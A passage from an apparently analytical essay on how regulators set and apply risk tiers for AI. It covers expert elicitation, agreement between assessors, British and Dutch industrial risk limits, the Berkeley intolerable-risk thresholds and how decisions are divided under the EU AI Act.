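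A tier brings back the problem of the doctor and the vet, because one decision has to serve people with different needs. Filters that block dangerous biology might protect the public but hinder a vaccine researcher. Anthropic partly avoids this by exempting some organisations from certain filters after checking their legitimacy and security. This is close to Jeffrey's proposal, since it allows different decisions for the vaccine researcher and an anonymous user.

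The 2025 decisions also lacked Jeffrey's division of labour, because each company both interpreted the tests and chose the tier. The companies could have come closer to it by publishing both an estimated probability and the cut-off they applied. Critics could then have disputed the estimate and the company's chosen level of caution separately.

An honest estimate of the probability of danger might be a wide range, as Betz recommends. If testers put it between 0.005 and 0.1, and the regulator's cut-off is 0.01, the evidence doesn't determine the tier. The regulator could ask for more tests, but the system needs a tier in the meantime. Anthropic's rule put such models in the higher tier, but a regulator more worried about false alarms could choose the lower one. The case for starting in the higher tier is strongest when a miss would be harder to undo than a false alarm. Anthropic could remove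 its filters if Opus 4 proved harmless, but it couldn't retrieve the model's weights if someone stole them under weaker protections.

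## What expert judgement contributes and how far assessors agree

Regulators often have to assign a tier before there is enough data to estimate a probability, so they usually ask experts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) prefer direct counts of harm, or estimates pieced together from partial records, and turn to experts only when neither is available. They would give no estimate if the experts can't reach a consensus or if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

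### How structured elicitation works

Structured elicitation means getting estimates from experts by a fixed procedure rather than through open discussion until a committee agrees. In a common version, the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others, and the feedback helps people notice that they have misread a question.

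Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found them through its own database, professional networks, colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people it invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds.

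The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the main question. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was to result from a particular risk over the next five years. In later rounds, they saw other experts' comments and charts of the panel's answers. The survey also filled in their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

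The researchers then averaged the points, which can hide a split among the experts. If ten experts each give a catastrophe a 20% chance, the average is 20%, but it is also 20% if five say 1% and five say 39%. If the high tier starts at 10%, everyone on the first panel would choose it, but only half of the second panel would.

### One scale for ten kinds of harm

The five levels covered ten kinds of harm, four of which are in this table:

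| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
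| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

Each row equates harms that have no common unit. The lower limits of the "substantial" row equate one casualty with a loss of $1 million. The "catastrophic" row equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers didn't mean to put a price on life, and they admit that the entries in a row may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

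They also changed the scale before the study began. The threshold for a catastrophic loss was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

Experts who expected a risk to cause several kinds of harm had to rate it at the highest severity level that any of those harms reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. This probably explains part of the gap between the panel's estimates and those from forecasting tournaments, one of which defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

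### What the panel concluded

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
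| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five a chance above 10% even with mitigations. Adding or multiplying these percentages doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one disaster could make another more likely.

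The ranking depends on how the researchers summarise the answers. Competitive dynamics ties for first place on average severity but comes fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. The average treats the steps between levels as equal, so an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm scores 3, the same as a certainty of substantial harm. In terms of deaths, an even chance of losing more than a million people scores the same as a certain loss of fewer than 100.

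The fall between the two scenarios is also hard to interpret. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short because they worried that figures, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law.

### How far apart the experts were

For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range of expert opinion, and it narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree. Up to 120 experts rated this risk. With 120 answers, an interval of this width implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points.

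Because no answer can be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means the answers were lopsided. The average and spread would be about the same if three-quarters of the experts had said 8% and a quarter had said 62%. The true pattern is surely less tidy, but Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophes. A regulator with a 10% cut-off would want to know how many experts were on each side of it, which the average doesn't show.

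The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested these ratings for consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The test doesn't explain this difference, since three of the five possible answers count as agreement when the median is 3 and only two when it is 5. Cases in the middle are the hardest to agree on, and they are often near a cut-off.

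Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability mostly factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, but they consider disagreement about who should be responsible for preventing harm mostly a matter of values. One expert compared AI developers to knife makers, who shouldn't be held responsible for stabbings, while another compared them to social media platforms, which should be held responsible for misinformation even though individuals spread it.

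Some of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the questions. One expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those in excess of the deaths expected under the most likely alternative, perhaps a blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Two experts could agree about every death and every value and still give different ratings if they answered this question differently.

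### Experts and the public

The panel does not represent experts in general or the wider public. About 68% of its members were men, and 79% of those whose region was recorded were in Europe or North America. Only two were in Africa and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists in a particular danger often rate disaster as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

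Members of the public may be more worried about AI than experts are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions a comparison of American voters and AI experts in which the voters thought society-wide risks from AI were more likely and more serious. Better evidence could show which group is closer to the truth about likelihood. The voters may rate the risks as more serious because they are misinformed about the effects, or because they care about things to which the experts give less weight.

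The MIT-led study found a similar discrepancy within its own panel. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but the specialists who rated its severity put it 20th. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate well-known dangers outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale leaves out. Overrating would be a factual mistake, while an omission would be a good reason to change the scale.

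For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States about scenarios in which AI fails, and asked eight experts to establish which failure each scenario illustrated. This is a sensible use of experts, because they know more about how these systems go wrong. Expert consensus would be a much weaker standard for judging how bad each failure is.

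Five experts from Africa and Latin America can't show how opinion varies between regions. Even a large survey would need careful interpretation, because people with the same values might rate the same harm differently. For example, people in a country with generous unemployment benefits might rate job losses from AI as less severe than people elsewhere do, since losing a job does less damage there.

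### Whether assessors choose the same tier

A written rule doesn't always settle which risk tier an AI product belongs in, although classifying one product is easier than estimating the world's AI risks and might be expected to produce more agreement. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) describes an early attempt by the German initiative appliedAI to classify 106 business systems using drafts of the EU's AI Act. The initiative found 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one that might be prohibited. It couldn't decide about the other 42, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

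The difficulty varied with the type of system. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Undefined terms caused many of the problems. For example, appliedAI couldn't tell whether software counts as a "safety component" if a backup would prevent any harm when it fails. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that some descriptions lacked necessary details. These problems concern rules and facts, and don't show that the assessors had different values. The study asked whether different people would agree, but it gave only one answer for each system, so it couldn't measure agreement.

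The final Act was still hard to apply. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions. In the observed sessions, several people answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, when they should have considered its intended use, and this often led to the wrong tier. Each person classified a different system, so this study can't show how often two people would agree either, but it does show that people can misclassify systems for reasons unrelated to values.

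### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each put 90% of systems in the low tier and 10% in the high tier. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88% of systems, they exceed chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 18, so κ is only 0.33. Similarly, in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

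*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring agreement on the AI Act's tiers. Two experts independently labelled each of 2,285 AI incidents drawn from news reports with one of the Act's four tiers, a cause and one or more types of risk. Their agreement was well above chance (κ = 0.74).

That figure covers all the labels together, so agreement on the tier alone could be higher or lower. A language model had also suggested labels before the experts saw the incidents, so two experts who both accepted a doubtful suggestion would count as agreeing, although they might have chosen different tiers without it.

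Zhang and colleagues then tested how well language models could reproduce the experts' labels. The models correctly identified whether the problem arose before or after deployment more than 90% of the time, but got the tier right only 50% to 54% of the time. These figures can exaggerate how much harder tiers are than timing, because a model can score well on timing by nearly always giving the most common answer. The gap is much smaller on the F1 score, which here gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The models scored 0.32 to 0.58 for timing and 0.35 to 0.40 for tiers.

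Missing facts may explain some of these errors. The models worked from five news summaries per incident, and a news story seldom describes a system's intended purpose, which usually determines its tier. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model that read scenarios generated for the test identified high-risk systems with an F1 score of 0.85. The two tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even with those scenarios, the line between limited and minimal risk was unclear, and a few keywords could move a system from one tier to the other.

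### Strict assessors and like-minded models

Assessors seem to agree less as a task requires more judgement. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements, and κ for each pair ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least where they needed specialist judgement to spot a source of risk. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) compared labels for 150 incidents involving children and found better agreement on the type of harm than on whether an incident was among the worst cases.

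Some experts are consistently stricter than others. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts rated how well technical documents complied with the AI Act, with three rating each document. Their agreement was about 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert tended to rate lower than the others and another higher, and without these two the figure rose to 0.79. The strict expert may have cared more about preventing harm, or may have understood the scale differently. The higher agreement without these two experts doesn't show that the other four were right.

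Disagreements between assessors are often small. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), for example, the people who rated harmful outputs mostly differed by a single level. This is reassuring for ranking systems roughly, but a one-level difference changes a provider's duties if the cut-off falls between the two levels.

Language models can agree with each other more than people do. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models sorted passages from privacy policies and agreed with each other at a Fleiss' κ of 0.86 (the version for more than two assessors). They agreed less with the majority view of three law students, at a κ of 0.63. The paper warns that the models probably learned from much of the same text and may share weaknesses. If three models assigned the same tier, a regulator would therefore have much less evidence for it than if three independent experts had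 agreed.

People can also disagree because they misunderstand their instructions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models that used the same written definitions, and the models were unanimous more often. Some of the people had put each conversation in a single category when they were supposed to consider every category separately. Better training could fix that without changing anyone's opinion about harm.

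### A study that could separate the causes

One agreement figure can't show why assessors agree or disagree, but an experiment could. Suppose researchers recruit 200 assessors from several countries, including engineers, lawyers and people whom AI systems have affected, and ask all of them to classify the same 60 systems. The researchers randomly divide them into four groups. Two groups get a short description of each system, and the other two get a full file with test results, instructions for use and records of complaints. One group of each pair gets only the legal text, and the other also gets definitions and worked examples. The κ values might look like this:

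| | Short description | Full file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal text only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Definitions and examples added | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In these invented results, giving assessors the full file raises agreement (κ) by 0.15 or 0.20, so missing facts caused some of the disagreement. Clearer rules raise it by 0.20 or 0.25, so unclear wording also caused some. The remaining disagreement might come from different values or from carelessness. The researchers could check for carelessness by asking everyone to classify ten of the systems again a month later, since people who change their answers in that time are unlikely to have changed their values.

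The researchers could test for values directly by asking assessors beforehand how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. During the task, assessors would record their estimate of each system's probability of harm. If two people give the same estimate, but the one who would accept more false alarms chooses the higher tier, their differing values are a likely explanation. A statistical model like the one in *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of how people and language models score comments, could separate an assessor's general strictness from disagreements about particular systems.

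The assessors should also say which tier they think each system ought to be in, regardless of the rules. If their agreement (κ) is 0.80 on the tier the rules require but only 0.45 on the tier they think is right, the definitions have helped them apply the rules consistently, but not all of them think the rules are good.

Errors that come from shared assumptions are the hardest to detect, because they produce agreement. RiskNet's method raises one version of this problem, which researchers could test by showing a model's suggested tier to a random half of the assessors and seeing whether that half agrees more. For factual questions, they could compare the assessors' estimates with what happens later. If every lawyer expects a ranker of job applicants to make few mistakes and it later makes thousands, they all made the same error. Researchers could not use later records to show that the lawyers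 had misjudged how bad a mistake is. They could only check whether people with other backgrounds, including applicants whom such software has rejected, share the lawyers' view.

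## Where the cut-offs are placed and who places them

Assessors can't agree on a tier until someone has drawn the lines between tiers. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations have drawn such lines for decades. They have long accident records and mostly measure severity in deaths, so if measurement alone could determine where a cut-off belongs, it should have done so in these industries.

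### Limits on the risk of death

Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sorts risks into three tiers: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company may run a tolerable risk only if it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE gives these guidelines for one person's yearly risk of death:

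| Tier | Workers | Members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

Most industries easily meet the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, as did about 1 in 389,000 service workers. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite".

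HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with a person's risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra one in a million is tiny by comparison, but so is an extra one in 500,000. HSE accepts that such boundaries are negotiated, "reflecting the value preferences of stakeholders" and what is practicable. *Risk criteria*, a guide by the risk consultancy DNV, similarly describes numerical limits as an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

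HSE also doesn't always follow its own numbers. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public each year, which is below the lower limit. HSE still took enforcement action, partly because it was unfair that some landlords were putting their tenants in danger by skipping cheap safety checks.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences tried to derive limits from the risks people already accept, a method explained in TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Safety Standards*. The committee started from a young man's yearly chance of dying in traffic, roughly 1 in 10,000, and multiplied it by a "policy factor" for how voluntary and beneficial an activity is. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory. The limit for a person's yearly risk of dying in a flood is therefore 1 in 100,000. If a flood would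 kill a tenth of the people in an area, the dikes may fail no more than once in 10,000 years.

This method uses evidence about behaviour, but it assumes that people find the risks they live with acceptable. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant because they can't afford to move hasn't shown that they accept the danger.

A difference between two countries' limits doesn't prove that they value life differently. The Dutch limit on the risk of death for homes near industrial sites is one in a million a year, 100 times stricter than the upper limit that Britain's HSE sets for the public. But companies usually have to keep risks well below HSE's limit. When a council asks about new housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against building where the risk of death is above 10 in a million, which is much closer to the Dutch figure. HSE explains that refusing permission for new houses costs little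 compared with making an existing site safer. A risk that is tolerable for existing homes can therefore be too high for new ones.

### A hundred deaths at once

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish a hundred separate deaths from one accident that kills a hundred people. For large accidents, engineers use an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. They then draw a limit line that the curve shouldn't cross:

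Highest allowed frequency = C / N^α

C is the allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how fast the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. On the logarithmic scales that engineers normally use, the line has a slope of minus α. Suppose two regulators both allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years, but choose different slopes:

| Deaths | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
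| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million years | 1 in 100 million years |

With a slope of −1, which TU Delft calls "risk neutral", an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so each death counts the same. With a slope of −2, which it calls "risk averse", the deadlier accident must be a hundred times as rare, so each death in it counts ten times as much.

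Evidence could give the regulators a reason to choose the steeper line. For example, a large explosion might overwhelm the local hospitals, so that other patients die too. But even after counting those deaths, the regulators could still disagree about whether losing a hundred people at once is worse than losing them one at a time, and the slope they choose reflects their answer.

British and Dutch officials have set different limits on the risk of fatal accidents at major industrial sites. In Britain, HSE treats a one in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people as the most a site may pose. The Dutch limit for such an accident is one in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter. The Dutch line starts by allowing an accident that kills at least one person once in 1,000 years, and its slope of −2 means that the allowed frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths.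 With a slope of −1 from the same starting point, the limit for 50 deaths would be one in 50,000, only ten times stricter than the British one. In practice the gap may be smaller, because Dutch authorities can approve a site that exceeds the limit if they give reasons.

HSE's staff used a slope of −1 to extend the British limit to other numbers of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors to rely mainly on the expected number of deaths, because recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. The dispute between expected risk and severity-first rules therefore also occurs in a field with far better data than AI.

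The British limit came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger from industrial sites there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE then based its general limit on the level of risk at Canvey. It warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit risks such as a dam bursting or a crush in a stadium.

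### The Berkeley thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies and governments on how to do this. They cover eight kinds of risk:

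- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- models that escape human oversight;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- deception;
- toxic content, including sexual images of children;
- discrimination;
- socioeconomic disruption.

This list is much broader than those most developers use. The first draft, from November 2024, covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. Raman and colleagues widened it after a workshop and a new draft of the EU's Code of Practice, because they had come to think that the most probable harms were gradual ones, such as large-scale discrimination by systems in important services. They left out environmental damage, though they say nobody should dismiss it.

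To derive a threshold, an assessor first identifies the possible harms and estimates their severity and probability. The assessor then decides which combinations of severity and probability are intolerable, and compares the model with a suitable baseline to see whether it adds "minimal" or "substantial" risk. Finally, the assessor sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin of safety in case the estimates are wrong. Raman and colleagues want companies, governments, researchers and civil society to deliberate over the thresholds together.

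Evidence contributes most to the estimates and the comparison with the baseline. Assessors need value judgements to decide which combinations are intolerable and how much added risk is "substantial". The width of the margin depends on both evidence and value judgements, since it should reflect how uncertain the estimates are and how bad it would be to underestimate the danger. Raman and colleagues say they prefer to "err on the side of safety", so they think missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

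Their definition of intolerable risk also includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". A survey could show whether chatbots make young people less religious or less deferential to their parents, but people would disagree about whether the change was unwelcome.

Borrowing a limit line from the chemical industry would do little to help AI regulators avoid these judgements, because the line sets absurdly low frequencies for the worst outcomes. If it allows ten deaths once in 10,000 years, a slope of −1 allows a million deaths once in a billion years, and a slope of −2 allows them once in 100 trillion years. No test of an AI model could show that it meets either limit. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A regulator could still use the slope to state how much priority it gives to the largest disasters,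 but it would need another way to decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

### Who decides under the AI Act

The EU's legislators drew some of the AI Act's lines themselves and left others to officials, engineers and companies. The tool that ranks job applicants shows how they divided the work:

| Who decides | What they decide | For the ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament and Council | Which uses to ban or list as high-risk | Hiring is on the high-risk list |
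| European Commission | Changes to the high-risk list, and guidance on reading it | When a CV tool is only clerical |
| Standards bodies | Technical ways to meet the duties | How to test for bias |
| Provider | The intended purpose, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | How large a gap in selection rates to accept, within discrimination law |
| Deployer | How to use the system | Whether a person reads the low-ranked applications |
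| National authorities | Whether to challenge the provider | Whether to order changes or a recall |

Most providers of high-risk systems also check their own compliance. Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. This duty would apply to a city council that uses the ranker, but generally not to a private employer.

Orwat and colleagues argue that the Act leaves value judgements to bodies without democratic authority. Their premise is that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty. Anyone who chooses a concept of fairness, weighs one right against another or sets the acceptable level of risk is deciding how far to protect those rights. The Act lets a standards committee or a company make these decisions, though voters can't remove either. Orwat and colleagues want further political and scientific debate before anyone settles these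 choices.

The standards bodies are private organisations, and engineers from industry do much of the drafting. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. If a committee wrote that a selection ratio of 0.7 was good enough, it would in effect be deciding how much inequality applicants must put up with.

Defenders of the Act can reply that legislators can't settle every case. Legislators would have to write a separate rule for each combination of product, use and harm, and engineers would make many of those rules obsolete within months. Companies also know far more than legislators about how their systems work and fail. Orwat and colleagues themselves note that EU data protection law often leaves room for judges to interpret it case by case, and that it's difficult to turn such law into general standards in advance. A parliament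 would have the same difficulty setting such standards for AI.

This reply justifies letting companies choose their methods, but it is a weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk. The provider of a ranker probably knows better than any legislator which tests will reveal unequal treatment, but it has no special knowledge of how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and it saves money if the limit is loose. HSE publishes limits and leaves the operator of a chemical plant to work out whether it meets them. EU legislators could similarly set a minimum selection ratio for rankers and let providers decide how to reach it. They couldn't do this for a harm such as loss of dignity, which has no agreed unit, but they could make providers publish the level of risk they chose and their reasons.

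EU legislators keep more control over some cut-offs than over others. Parliament and the Council can each block a change that the Commission makes to the high-risk list, but neither can veto a provider's decision that its system's remaining risk is acceptable. A national authority can step in later, but only after it finds out that something is wrong.

The 2026 amendments gave the Commission more discretion over the high-risk duties but left their timing to legislators. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as its recitals explain, the Commission may now limit some of these duties for a product where other EU law protects people equally well. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on whether standards were ready. The speed of the standards bodies would then have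 affected when people got legal protection. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

### Three changes to the EU's lists

Legislators have moved several of the EU AI Act's cut-offs since the Commission proposed it in 2021. They can move a cut-off because of new evidence, new technology or a political bargain, and the reason affects how much authority the new cut-off deserves.

Between 2021 and 2024, the EU moved emotion recognition at work into the banned tier of its AI Act. The Commission's proposal required anyone using such a system to tell the people exposed to it, but didn't ban it. In June 2023, Parliament voted to ban it at work, in education, in policing and at borders. The final Act bans it only at work and in education.

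New evidence is unlikely to explain this ban, because psychologists had published a major review questioning the science in 2019, two years before the proposal. The two reasons in the Act, weak science and unequal power, don't explain why the ban covers workplaces but not borders. The software is no more reliable at a border than in an office, and an asylum seeker has even less power than an employee. National governments may have thought security justified the use, or may have refused to give up a tool for their police. Either way, the limit reflects political priorities more than any measurement.

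One of the 2026 amendments banned "nudifier" applications, which produce realistic nude images of people without their consent. Legislators point to the "widespread use" of such systems since they adopted the Act. *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a news agency report in the Khaleej Times, describes global outrage that year over images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. Software that undressed women in photographs had existed since 2019, so legislators could have banned it in the original Act. They did so only after far more people could make these images and the public saw it happening.

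This line therefore moved mainly because of new technology, and the scandal made the change urgent. The value judgement behind the ban was hardly contested. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the ban a "red line", and an Irish minister quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) said that Ireland and other member states had pushed for it.

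Deciding exactly where to draw the line was harder. Legislators had to justify limiting freedom of expression, so the ban on intimate images excludes cartoons. A provider's safeguards don't have to stop every prohibited image, but they must at least "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of one. If a filter stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts and people make a million attempts, 1,000 get through. Engineers can measure that rate and compare it with the best available filters, but an authority still has to decide whether it's low enough.

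The narrower definition of a "safety component" moved a cut-off in the other direction by taking some software out of the high-risk tier. Legislators justified this change by citing companies' experience that preparing for the Act was more burdensome than expected, rather than new accident data. Under the error-cost rule, this is evidence about the cost of a false alarm, and it can be a good reason to move a cut-off even without new evidence about the danger.

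Bargaining probably also played a part. Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026) reported that the deal of May 2026 eased duties for industry and added the nudifier ban. The European Parliament then voted on the whole package, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its summary of the adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A member who wanted the ban but opposed delaying the high-risk duties couldn't support one and reject the other in that vote, so the result doesn't show how much support each change had.

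Some critics think legislators should have relaxed the Act much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, Brussels has mostly gained time. The criticism fits the delay well, since postponing a duty doesn't make it any lighter. It fits the safety-component change less well, because a provider whose product leaves the high-risk tier no longer has to meet that tier's duties.

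Whether the duties are excessive depends on what they cost and how much harm they prevent. Researchers can't measure either properly until companies have to comply, which for most listed uses will be in December 2027. Even then, the figures won't determine how much paperwork is justified to prevent one wrongful rejection.

### Asking the public

If cut-offs depend on values, one remedy is to consult the people they will affect. British officials did so in the 1990s when drafting rules on work with lead. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 ban employers from giving certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture to anyone under 18 or to women who could become pregnant. In the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) terms, the risk of these jobs is unacceptable for those workers, whatever the benefits.

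HSE justifies the ban for women by citing evidence that lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult. For young people, it cites the public consultation on the draft rules, which confirmed that people were still worried about teenagers doing this work. Blood tests could not have indicated that the public wanted extra protection for the young.

The consultation was weaker evidence of what the whole country wanted, because anyone can respond but those who do are often employers, unions and campaigners. HSE also mentions consultations on licensing adventure centres for young people and on older bans on lead glazes and a cancer-causing chemical. In each, as with the lead rules, the public "confirmed" what officials already thought. The officials may have understood public opinion well, or they may have asked too late for the answers to change much.

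The Berkeley workshop helped change a proposal, perhaps because Raman and colleagues held it while they were still deciding which harms to cover. But its participants came from universities, companies, civil society groups and governments, so they were consulting specialists rather than the general public.

An AI regulator could combine the strengths of both by asking a random sample of residents, before it writes a draft, how many harmless systems they would burden with extra duties to catch one dangerous one. It could explain the evidence to them first. HSE has funded related research. Its *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes a study of people's views, as citizens, on the principles that should guide life-saving decisions.

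A representative sample could still choose a cut-off that is unfair to a minority. If a ranker mostly harms Black applicants, a majority who will never face that harm might accept a lower selection ratio than those applicants would. The regulator could separately report the answers of the people most at risk, but it would then have to decide how much extra weight to give those answers.

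## Separating facts from values and testing which tiers depend on values

A regulator who wants experts to supply the facts and the public to supply the values has to know which questions to put to each group. The US Congress faced this problem around 1980, after bitter disputes over how federal agencies regulated saccharin, asbestos and other suspected causes of cancer. It ordered a study of whether to separate the scientists who assess a chemical's risks from the officials who decide what to do about them.

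### Assessors and managers

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) was the result. Its committee distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to describe what a hazard does to people's health, from risk management, which weighs the policy options and chooses one. Assessment has up to four steps:

- hazard identification, which asks whether a chemical causes a particular illness;
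- dose-response assessment, which asks how the probability of illness rises with the dose;
- exposure assessment, which asks how much of the chemical people take in;
- risk characterisation, which combines the results and describes the uncertainty.

Managers then add engineering, economic, social and political considerations. For the tool that ranks job applicants, an assessor would measure how unequally it treats equally qualified people, and a manager would decide how much inequality puts the tool in the high tier.

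The committee wanted a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and managing them, but advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation. It thought that the main problem was a lack of data, which a reorganisation wouldn't supply, and that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other.

*Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010), a philosophy paper, gives two reasons why citizens might want the division and might elect managers but not assessors: they want managers to serve society's goals, and they don't want politics to influence the facts.

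### Values inside the assessment

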